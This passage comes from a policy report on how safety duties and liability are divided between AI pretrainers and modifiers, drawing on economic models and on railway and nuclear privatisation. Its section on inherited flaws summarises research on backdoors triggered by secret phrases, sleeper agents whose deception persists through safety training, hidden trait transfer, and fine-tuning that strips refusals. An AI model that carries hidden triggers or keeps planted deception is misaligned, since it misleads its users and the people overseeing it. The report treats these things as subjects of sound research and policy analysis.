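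That estimate assumes that the person already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the real obstacle, and note that the harmless biology datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to collect. So filtering is probably more effective against a careless modifier or an amateur than against an expert group with its own data.

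A legitimate company could also undo a filter without meaning to. If a vaccine maker downloaded a filtered model and trained it on its library of virology papers, it would put back some of what the pretrainer removed, and it might not know the model had been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

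Filtering has other limits as well:

- A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well when the test included a passage with the answer in it, so an agent that can search the web may find what its pretraining left out.
- It works for specialised facts and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything.
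- Some knowledge, such as how to find software flaws, is too useful to remove. Company A could hardly remove household chemistry from a model that is supposed to answer questions about cleaning.
- The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 150 times as many. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. They also report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

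In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers removed unsafe pictures from the pretraining data of image generators and then fine-tuned the models on safe pictures only. The share of unsafe output rose in every case. Language models differ from image generators in many ways, but it would be rash to assume that filtering their pretraining data protects them permanently.

Current data filtering can also be quite basic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developer removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information before pretraining. The developer plans to add filters for individual harms in future training. A company that modifies the model and reads only that the pretrainer "filtered the data for safety" could easily assume that the filters removed much more.

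### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a pretrainer can't be sure that its safeguards will last, it can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It made private versions of the model that were as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computer systems, and compared them with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

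OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first was whether a skilled attacker could bring the larger model up to "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's own safety framework. The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level, and an internal safety group agreed that they had not reached "High". The second was whether the release would add much to what people could already do in biology with open models. Another open model already scored about as well on most tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

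A careful pretrainer should run this sort of check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before any open release, because ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on the harm it could do after modification. Yet as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

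The result is weak evidence that other models are safe, though, including more recent ones. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 five months later, and by July 2026 GLM-5.2 was good enough to help Hugging Face investigate a serious attack. Even in 2025 the margin was narrow. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A more capable open model might well exceed the threshold that gpt-oss stayed below.

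The finding has also become less reliable for gpt-oss itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that post-training methods keep improving. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can therefore now apply methods that OpenAI's testers didn't have.

If each publisher only has to answer the second question, by showing that its model is not much more dangerous than the best open model already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. The first question uses a fixed level of danger, which protects against this as long as the company doesn't change the level.

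It is also hard to know when a worst-case test has found the worst case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem. OpenAI could use some of the best training methods available, while a small publisher would probably test less thoroughly and find less risk. A regulator might therefore want someone else to run the test, or at least want to set a minimum level of effort.

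The test matters for liability because it creates a record of what the pretrainer knew. A company that tested carefully and found little danger has a good defence to a claim that the release was negligent, while one that found serious danger and released the model anyway has almost none. But OpenAI tested what an expert attacker could do, so company B can't use the results to judge whether refusals would survive training on its customer-service data. Published tests with ordinary business data would be more useful to most modifiers.

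### Flaws that come with the base model

Later training may remove a model's safeguards, but a modifier can't count on it to remove hidden flaws.

The most common inherited problem is dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford review many attempts to remove abilities after pretraining and conclude that removing them is extremely hard. More refusal training by a modifier may only hide the knowledge until the next company fine-tunes the model.

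Bias is harder to attribute. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including how fairly it treated different groups of patients. The medical training strengthened the base model's prejudices, perhaps because clinical records contain prejudices of their own.

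That comparison also shows how to divide the blame. If the unmodified base model treats patients just as unfairly, the modified model inherited the flaw. If the base model treats them better, the modifier introduced or worsened the flaw. Anyone can run this check on an open-weight model by downloading the original. With a fine-tuning API, the owner may be the only one who still has the exact version the customer started from, so it would make sense for contracts to require the owner to keep a copy.

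Some flaws pass from model to model through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' work to make a version of GPT-4.1 that misbehaved broadly. They had it write lists of numbers and threw out any list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists could still pick up the misbehaviour. A modifier that trains on another model's output could inspect every line and find nothing wrong, so it also has to ask which model produced the data and whether anyone tested that model.

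The hardest flaw to find is a backdoor. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that misbehaved when a request contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, it gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of their usual 330 requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, and would have passed most safety checks. With the phrase added, it did so for 63.3%. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can also be hidden this way, appearing only when a trigger is present.

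Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, so they don't show how often a flaw planted during pretraining would survive. But a modifier faces much the same problem in either case, because it doesn't know the trigger phrase. The House committees asked Cursor for every backdoor search on its Chinese models, but even a long list of clean results could not have ruled out a backdoor. A search can still be worth doing, because it might catch a crude backdoor and would show that the company had taken some care.

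Later training may weaken a planted or accidental flaw without removing it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that works with images. After harmful training, one of its answers scored 95 for misalignment. After further, harmless training, its answer to the same question scored 55 but was still judgmental and relied on stereotypes. Betley and colleagues report a more hopeful follow-up, in which a fairly small number of good examples notably reduced emergent misalignment, even when they came from an unrelated subject. They also cite earlier work on "sleeper agents", models in which planted deception persisted through safety training. A flaw hidden on purpose may be harder to train away than one that arose by accident.

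These problems get worse as more companies modify a model in turn. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified many times in several countries, so any participant can introduce a flaw and it is hard to tell who did. If each later company kept a copy of the model it received, investigators could test the copies in order and find when the flaw appeared, provided they knew what to look for.

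### Who can add, remove and detect each one

| Safeguard or flaw | Who can add it | Who can remove it | Who can detect it, or notice its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Pretrainer or modifier | Anyone who trains the model further, often by accident | Anyone who can question the model before and after training |
| Filtered pretraining data | Pretrainer only | Anyone with the weights and suitable data, including a modifier who trains on the missing subject for good reasons | Pretrainer, from its records; others only by testing what the model knows |
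| Filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use | Deployer or host | Deployer or host; anyone with the weights can run the model without them | Deployer or host |
| Dangerous knowledge | Mostly the pretrainer; a modifier through its own data | Nobody reliably after pretraining, though refusals can hide it | Pretrainer, through worst-case tests; a skilled modifier |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Usually the modifier | Modifier, at least in part, with further training | Modifier, if it tests more than refusals |
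| Bias against groups of people | Pretrainer or modifier | Modifier, in part, though its data may make the bias worse | Anyone who compares answers about different groups; comparison with the base model shows where the bias arose |
| Traits passed on through another model's output | Whoever trains on that output | Uncertain | Modifier, by testing both models; inspecting the data is not enough |
| Backdoor | Anyone who trains the model or supplies its data | Later modifiers may weaken it but can't be sure it has gone | Whoever planted it; others only if they happen on the trigger |

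## Whether divided responsibility lowers spending on safety

Filtering pretraining data costs the pretrainer money, and retesting a model after fine-tuning costs the modifier money. Each company will weigh that cost against what it would lose by doing nothing. In a chain, a company may pay the whole cost of a safeguard but get only part of the benefit. It may also free-ride, doing less because it expects another company to do more.

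### What each company stands to lose

The earlier point that a company exempt from liability will spend too little on safety rests on Steven Shavell's work on accidents. It covers accidents that either of two people could prevent. For example, a driver can slow down, and a pedestrian can look before crossing. If drivers never have to pay for injuries, they have no legal reason to slow down, but if they always have to pay in full, pedestrians have no extra legal reason to look.

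A pretrainer and a modifier are in a similar position, except that the person who gets hurt may be a stranger to both. Suppose, using invented figures, that their product causes an average of $10,000 of harm a year, and that each company could take a precaution that would cut this by $3,000. If only the modifier is liable, the pretrainer won't take its precaution even if it costs only $100. If each company pays half the damages, each precaution saves the company that takes it $1,500. The company will pay for a precaution that costs $1,000 but not one that costs $2,000, although the second would also prevent $3,000 of harm. Sharing the damages gives both companies a reason to act, but a weaker one than bearing the whole loss would.

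A negligence rule can avoid this problem. Suppose a court expects each company to take its $2,000 precaution, and only a company that skipped it has to pay. If the modifier has been careful and the pretrainer has not, the pretrainer must pay for all the remaining harm, which averages $7,000 a year, so spending $2,000 is cheaper. But this rule depends on an agreed standard of care, which AI companies still lack, and once both companies have been careful, the victims of the remaining $4,000 of harm get nothing.

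This doesn't mean that every company should spend more. In the earlier example of 1,000 businesses fine-tuning one model, it was cheapest for the pretrainer to do nothing extra. A company has a reason to weigh the cost of its own precaution against the expected loss only if it bears part of that loss, and it may still decide that the precaution isn't worth the cost.

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, recommends identifying the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it as precisely as possible. This is good advice when one company has most of the control, such as a deployer that decides whether an agent may delete a database. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, thinks that looking for a single best actor misses the point, because a rule aimed at one company also changes what the others do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource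 safety?*, he compares AI rules to a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks, knowing that restaurants must do a final inspection.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model, which they have since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A pretrainer and a modifier build one product in turn:

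1. A regulator announces minimum levels of safety, or floors. It can set one for the pretrainer's model, one for the finished product, or both.
2. The pretrainer decides how much safety and performance to build into its model, or drops out.
3. The modifier sees the result and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product earns revenue that depends on its final safety and performance, and the companies divide the revenue in fixed proportions.

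If either company drops out, neither earns anything. Improvements also get more expensive as a company makes more of them.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for safety alone. Suppose the product's revenue equals its total safety, on an arbitrary scale, and the companies split the revenue equally. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds. The paper solves this case when there is no regulation. The other figures below are a simplified illustration worked out from its formulas, and the paper does not report them.

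A company that adds an amount *x* of safety receives 0.5*x* in extra revenue and pays *x*². Its profit from doing so, 0.5*x* − *x*², is highest when *x* is 0.25. So each company adds 0.25, and the product's total safety is 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.45, which it already exceeds, but sets no floor for the pretrainer's model. If the pretrainer then adds nothing, the modifier must either add 0.45 by itself or have no product to sell. Adding 0.45 costs 0.2025 and brings in 0.225, so the modifier does it for a profit of 0.0225. The pretrainer gets the other 0.225 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

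Without the rule, this would have been a bad plan, because the modifier would have added only its usual 0.25 and the pretrainer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

| Rule | Pretrainer adds | Modifier adds | Total safety | Pretrainer earns | Modifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
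| Finished product must reach 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Pretrainer's model must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Pretrainer's model must reach 0.40 and finished product 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| None, but one company does both jobs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 in total | (same company) |

In this example, a floor on the finished product backfires only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. With a lower floor, the pretrainer earns more by continuing to invest. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer, even though it applies only to the modifier. But with a floor of 0.80, the pretrainer invests just enough to keep the modifier from dropping out, and the modifier makes no profit. A real modifier in that position would probably close or find other work.

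### Why rules for both companies can help both

With floors of 0.40 and 0.80, each company adds 0.40 and earns 0.24, compared with 0.1875 without a rule. It may seem odd that the companies need a law to do something profitable.

Promises alone would not work, because the modifier moves last. Suppose each company promises to add 0.40. Once the pretrainer has done so, the modifier can earn 0.2625 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.24 if it keeps its promise. The pretrainer would then earn 0.165, less than with no agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't add the 0.40. The floors solve the problem because they prevent the modifier from going back on its promise.

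A contract could do the same if it specified how safe each company's work had to be and a court could check. Laufer and colleagues model only contracts that divide the revenue, and leave other kinds to future work. A regulator would also have to measure safety, and safety scores can change with trivial differences in how a company fine-tunes a model. So a floor may not be much easier to enforce than such a contract, but it has the advantage of also covering companies that would never have signed one.

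A single company that did both jobs would choose total safety of 1.00, twice what the separate companies choose. Each separate company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue, while the combined company gets all of it. This is probably the best economic argument for integration on safety grounds. But it assumes that the combined company does both jobs as cheaply as two specialists would, and that its managers know where safety spending is needed. OpenAI owned every stage in July 2026 and still failed to apply its own product's safeguards to its research. Floors could produce the same result without a merger. In another of the paper's examples, floors of 0.50 and 1.00 bring total safety to 1.00, and each company earns 0.25.

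### How far the backfiring result extends

The range of floors that backfire depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the pretrainer gets 10%, floors backfire only between 0.475 and 0.50, because the pretrainer was already adding very little safety. The range is wider when the pretrainer gets a larger share, so the most worrying case is a powerful pretrainer with weak customers.

Letting the companies renegotiate how they split revenue doesn't solve the problem. Laufer and colleagues work through a case where the finished product must reach a safety level of at least 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The pretrainer gets almost 88% of the revenue, and each company adds 0.245 to safety. Total safety still falls slightly, to 0.49, and the company that modifies the model makes no profit.

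The full model includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the modifier will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation, provided that costs rise as the model assumes. The result covers cases where safety work makes performance cheaper to improve and cases where the two conflict slightly. Floors that apply only to the pretrainer never backfire in the model, though they may leave the pretrainer worse off.

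The proof shows that a harmful floor exists, but not that regulators are likely to choose it. A regulator would have to set the floor just below what the market already provides. This is plausible, because a government that wants to avoid burdening companies may well make their existing practices compulsory. The harm would then come from what the pretrainer stopped doing, which an inspector who checked only the finished product might never see.

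### Harm that customers don't pay for

In these examples, the companies earn more when the product is safer. That assumption is reasonable for faults that customers notice, since a hospital will pay more for software that summarises doctors' notes correctly. It is much less reasonable for harm to outsiders. A customer who buys a coding agent may pay nothing extra to protect strangers whose computers it could break into.

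If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies in the model provide none without regulation. A safety floor can't make the product less safe in that case, though the pretrainer can still leave all the safety work to the modifier. So the finding that a floor can backfire applies mainly to faults that customers already pay companies to avoid, and liability matters most for the others.

Suppose, in the same simplified example, that each unit of safety also spares outsiders harm worth 1, and that every company stays in business and can pay for the harm. Counting both customers and outsiders, the best total would be 2.00.

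| Who pays for harm to outsiders | Pretrainer adds | Modifier adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The modifier | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Each company pays half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nobody, but one company does both jobs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One company does both jobs and pays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under strict liability for the modifier, the pretrainer gains nothing here by cutting back on safety because, unlike a floor, strict liability doesn't require the modifier to reach a fixed level of safety whatever the pretrainer does. A negligence standard could work more like a floor. If a court protects any deployer from liability once its product reaches a certain level of safety, and the deployer always reaches that level, the pretrainer may leave more of the work to the deployer.

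Sharing the damages equally gives the same total safety as putting them all on the modifier, but the companies spend 0.50 between them instead of 0.625, because neither has to make the most expensive improvements alone. A single company that wasn't liable would also stop at a total safety of 1.00, so common ownership doesn't replace liability when outsiders get hurt. Only a single company that has to pay for the harm reaches 2.00. To match that, the two separate companies would need further terms in their contract, or a rule that made each bear more than half of the loss.

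The model also assumes that a modifier can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce it, as experiments have repeatedly found. If fine-tuning wiped out half of whatever the pretrainer added, then in the version without outsiders or regulation the pretrainer would add 0.125 instead of 0.25, because it would earn only half as much from each improvement. Total safety would fall to about 0.31. Fine-tuning therefore destroys part of the pretrainer's work and also makes the pretrainer less willing to do it, at least for safeguards that don't last. Filtering the pretraining data would be a better investment than training more refusals if the filter's effects survive fine-tuning better.

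### What changes when customers compete

Most base models have more than one customer, and those customers often compete. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a pretrainer that rents its model to several rival companies. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The pretrainer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and then the agencies compete for sales. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the agency loses money through fines or damage to its reputation. In the main version of the model, the pretrainer pays nothing for mistakes, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer base model saves the agencies money, and the pretrainer can recover part of that saving through higher fees.

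Each extra example of safety training prevents fewer mistakes than the one before, so an agency adds examples only until the next one would cost more than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this point comes at 1,000 useful examples. If the pretrainer's training is worth 400 of them, the agency adds 600. If the pretrainer cuts back to 300, the agency adds 700. The total stays at 1,000 unless the pretrainer's training alone is worth more than that, in which case the agency adds nothing.

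A safety floor of 900 would change nothing, because the agency already reaches 1,000, but a floor of 1,200 would make the chatbot safer. Tsoy finds no floor, upstream or downstream, that reduces total safety, though a very strict one could drive the pretrainer out of the market or lead the agencies not to use AI.

The pretrainer may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry itself, because it pays for all of its safety training but captures only part of what the agencies save. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee. Having many customers increases the pretrainer's investment, since one improvement to its model saves money for all of them. With enough customers, the pretrainer may do so much safety training that they add none of their own. It also tends to invest more when it charges a subscription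 than when it charges per token, partly because a per-token charge discourages customers from using the model.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. But competition also reduces their profits, and with them the return on safety spending, so adding more competitors can lower each agency's safety target. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, similarly find that lower prices can leave companies with less reason to spend on fine-tuning, though their model covers product quality, not safety. In that model, policies that increase competition over quality always help consumers, while policies that increase competition over price help only when computing or data preparation is expensive. If safety works like other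 kinds of quality, a regulator that wants more competition should probably start by making products' safety easy to compare.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to how Laufer and colleagues model costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. Competition seems to matter less than the assumptions about costs and benefits, because in Tsoy's model an agency's safety spending doesn't depend on how much its rivals spend. Laufer and colleagues also still found the backfiring result when they let companies bargain over revenue.

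The more important difference is how a modifier responds to a less safe base model. In the simplified version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the modifier adds 0.25 whatever the pretrainer has done. If the pretrainer cuts back, the product becomes less safe and the pretrainer loses revenue, which discourages it from doing so. A floor weakens this deterrent because the modifier has to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up the difference even without a rule. The pretrainer already accounts for this when deciding how much to invest, so a weak floor gives it no new opportunity to cut back.

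Tsoy's finding of no backfiring therefore shows only that a weak rule doesn't make matters worse. It isn't evidence that companies don't free-ride, because the pretrainer can leave work to its customers from the start. Customers limit this by paying less for a model that needs more work.

Either assumption could be right for some kinds of safety work. If the work is buying more examples of good behaviour, each example may cost about the same and help a little less than the last, as in Tsoy's model. If it is testing, a small company may run out of experienced staff, so each further test costs more, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption.

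In both models, modifiers also know more than many real ones do. A company can make up for a weak base model only if it knows the model is weak. Otherwise, even without a rule, the pretrainer could do less on safety and its customers would not do more to compensate. A document like the one that comes with an unfinished truck would help modifiers respond as Tsoy assumes they do.

To test whether divided responsibility lowers spending on safety, researchers could compare how much companies spend on it when they modify base models of different quality. Until someone does, the closest evidence comes from other industries. For example, there are some signs that mortgage lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans.

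Tsoy's result has other conditions:

- The agencies are alike, and using AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business.
- The cost of doing no extra safety training is small compared with the profits in the market.
- The regulator enforces its rules perfectly.
- The model covers everyday mistakes that become rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

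We therefore can't use the model to predict what would happen with a base model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Harm on that scale could exceed everything the companies own, and nobody could expect it to shrink smoothly as they collected more examples. Laufer and colleagues don't exclude catastrophes in the same way, but they represent every kind of safety with one number, and companies in their model never go bankrupt. Neither model is a good basis for deciding how much a company should spend to prevent a disaster.

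### When liability only changes the fee

Tsoy also considers what happens if the pretrainer becomes liable for accidents in its customers' businesses. If the law only moves existing liability from customers to the pretrainer, the pretrainer charges higher fees, and nothing else changes.

Suppose a deployer expects to pay $100,000 a year for its chatbot's accidents and pays the pretrainer a fee of $300,000. A new law makes the pretrainer pay $60,000 of the accident costs, so the pretrainer raises its fee to $360,000. The deployer now pays $40,000 for accidents and $360,000 for the model, so its total is still $400,000. The pretrainer still has $300,000 left after paying its share of the accident costs. Both companies have the same reasons to prevent accidents as before.

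This would make it much less important to settle whether pretrainers or deployers should pay. But Tsoy's result assumes that the two companies negotiate the deployer's safety training at the same time as the fee. If the contract left out safety training, the deployer would pay only 40% of the cost of an accident but all of the cost of preventing one, so it would have a reason to do less of it. To prevent this, the pretrainer would have to write safety requirements into the contract and check that the deployer met them, which is much easier if the pretrainer hosts the model.

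The result also doesn't apply to new liability, such as a law that lets outsiders sue when they previously had to bear their own losses. In Tsoy's model, new liability makes accidents more expensive for the companies, so they spend more on preventing them. It also makes AI products less profitable, so the companies offer less and have less reason to invest in them. Safety spending rises if the companies can prevent most accidents and may fall if they would have to pay for many accidents whatever they did. Many liability proposals for AI would create new claims as well as move old ones, so their supporters shouldn't expect fees to offset the whole effect.

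Open weights are a clearer exception, because a publisher that gives its model away has no fee to raise. Some publishers could still charge their larger users, for example by including a payment for the risk in a commercial partnership like Cursor's for using Kimi.

In Tsoy's model, fees are also the pretrainer's only reward for safety, and a pretrainer that gives its AI away earns none. Tsoy therefore finds that total safety would generally be lower if customers used an open-weight AI. This finding is too pessimistic about a publisher that cares about its reputation or about the danger itself, as OpenAI presumably did when it tested gpt-oss. Liability could give other publishers a financial reason to do the same.

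Some modifiers are also judgment-proof. A start-up with $500,000 that causes $10 million of harm can lose only the $500,000, so it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. If the law makes a solvent pretrainer pay instead, the pretrainer takes on a cost that the start-up would mostly have left unpaid. The pretrainer would therefore want a much higher fee, or proof that the start-up had tested its product, before agreeing to supply it.

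## What separation did to safety in railways and electricity

Economic models can show how dividing the work might weaken safety, but not how often it does. Railways and electricity offer some evidence, because governments broke up many integrated companies in the 1990s and kept counting accidents and breakdowns. Telephone companies and banks went through separations too, but had fewer physical accidents to count.

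### Track and trains in Britain

State-owned British Rail once ran both the track and the trains on Britain's main lines. From April 1994 the government split it into about 100 organisations and privatised them, according to Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management, in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*. This divided the safety duties roughly as follows:

| Organisation | Main safety duties in the late 1990s |
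|---|---|
| Railtrack | Keep the track safe, write the industry's safety standards, supervise its contractors |
| Maintenance contractors, such as Balfour Beatty | Inspect and repair the track |
| Companies that owned the trains, and companies that ran them | Show that the trains met the standards, and run them safely |
| Independent acceptance bodies | Check new trains against the standards |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Regulate the whole industry |

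On 17 October 2000 an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 185 km/h. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Passing wheels had opened small cracks in a rail, and the cracks grew until the rail broke into pieces. Engineers call this rolling contact fatigue. It depends on the pressure between wheel and rail, on the forces from braking, acceleration and suspension, and on how many wheels pass.

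The people who design trains, run them and maintain the track all affect how quickly a rail cracks. The engineer Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, traces the cracking to decisions that different groups made for unrelated reasons, such as cutting costs or improving wheelchair access. Nobody had considered how these decisions together would affect the rail. Under British Rail, the chairman was ultimately accountable for safety, and every department could consult the same technical centre. After privatisation, no person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the whole railway.

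The official inquiry, which Kemp quotes, placed the blame more narrowly, finding that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Both companies had clear duties, but Railtrack had lost much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors and struggled to check their work. The manager in charge of quality standards for the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". A letter in December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's specification did not guard against this kind of fatigue. After the crash, Railtrack didn't know how many other rails were in the same condition, and imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits.

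Kemp thinks the inquiry should have said more about how privatisation created these conditions, though some of Kemp's own evidence counts against blaming privatisation. British Rail had studied this type of fatigue in the 1970s, yet never mentioned it in its specifications for new trains, and it had never managed the contact between wheel and rail especially well. Kemp also notes that airlines, airports and air traffic control have separate owners and a very good safety record. Separation probably made the problem at Hatfield harder to notice and fix, but some of the problem existed before privatisation.

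The courts held both companies responsible. Railway Gazette (2005) reported that Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to health and safety offences and that a jury convicted Network Rail, which had taken over Railtrack in 2002. Five managers and employees were cleared. The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million, according to Network Rail (2005). The trade magazine Building reported that Balfour Beatty's fine was later reduced to £7.5 million.

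Network Rail also stopped using contractors for maintenance and did the work itself. This gave the track a single duty holder, which made the cause of the next serious failure easier to establish but didn't prevent it. In February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg, in Cumbria, after a set of points (the moving rails that guide a train from one track to another) came apart. Network Rail had missed an inspection and didn't fully understand how the points' parts worked, according to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*. The company accepted responsibility.

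### Accident rates before and after privatisation

One crash can't show whether the whole railway became more dangerous. Evans examined almost all fatal railway accidents, and the most important non-fatal train accidents, from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per train-kilometre had already been falling under British Rail, so Evans extended that trend beyond 1993 and compared the privatised railway with it. Simply comparing the years before and after privatisation would have made the new owners look responsible for progress that was already under way.

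In an invented example, a railway has 10 accidents for a given amount of traffic, and this number is falling by 5% a year. After ten years, the trend predicts about six. If the railway is privatised and has eight accidents that year, it is safer than before but less safe than the trend predicted.

Evans told BBC News in *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) that most types of accident on Britain's railway had fallen faster after privatisation than before, and that about 150 people had probably survived who would otherwise have died. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar replied that privatisation had contributed to crashes such as Hatfield. Both could be right, since privatisation may have caused some accidents and prevented others, or coincided with improvements that outweighed the harm it did.

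The main strength of this evidence is its long record. Its main weakness is the lack of a second British railway that stayed whole, for comparison. The prediction also depends on the assumed trend. In the invented example, assuming a fall of 4% a year gives 6.6 accidents after ten years, while assuming 6% gives 5.4. Some of the improvement also had other causes. Regulations made in 1999 required equipment that automatically stops many trains from passing red signals, and the industry fitted it across the network by the end of 2003. Passengers might have gained just as much from this equipment under British Rail.

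Evans also reviewed research from Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Great Britain. The few relevant studies gave no evidence that restructuring had harmed railway safety. This is good reason to doubt that separating track from trains is generally dangerous, although it doesn't rule out a small effect or a serious problem at a particular boundary between companies.

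### Putting the railway back together

The British government is now reversing the separation. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a new public body, Great British Railways, that would run the track and most passenger trains, and call it the railway's "directing mind". The government's case is mostly about unreliable services, unhappy passengers and poor value for money, so the reform isn't evidence that the separated railway was unsafe. But accountability is also part of the argument. A minister told the House of Lords that "no one takes responsibility when things go wrong", in a speech that Westminster Brief's *Railways Bill* reproduces.

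Ten of the 14 English operators under contract with the Department for Transport were publicly owned by 13 October 2026, according to the department's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways' services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western Railway was due to follow on 13 December, and the government expected to complete the transfers by the end of 2027. The Bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November, with its report stage due on the 18th, according to the campaign group We Own It. Rail Technology Magazine expected the new body to begin work about 12 months after the Bill becomes law, which now means around the end of 2027 at the earliest.

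Great British Railways would run trains and also decide which other companies' trains could use its track. Much the same conflict of interest led the US Congress to pass the Hepburn Act. The Bill would therefore allow appeals against these decisions and keep the Office of Rail and Road as an independent regulator.

### American nuclear plants under new owners

American nuclear plants provide a better comparison, because only some of them were sold. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned the country's power reactors, and they usually also owned the power lines and sold the electricity. State regulators set prices that broadly covered the utilities' costs. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent generating companies that sold power at market prices.

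Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety to make more money. Others expected them to manage the reactors better and work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns, as Hausman (2011) recorded in an early version of a study of the sales. A 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in $960,000 a day if it sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, an invented but plausible price. An independent owner can lose that income when the reactor shuts down, while a regulated utility could often still recover much of its costs from customers.

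Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the plants that were sold with the change at those that weren't. In an invented example, unplanned shutdowns fall from 2.0 to 1.0 a year at the sold plants and from 2.0 to 1.4 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sales is the extra fall of 0.4. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. That is fairly plausible here, because whether a utility sold its reactor depended largely on its state's electricity policy.

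Meltdowns are too rare to compare, so Hausman used warning signs: unplanned events that could lead to an accident, fires, serious enforcement action by the federal safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

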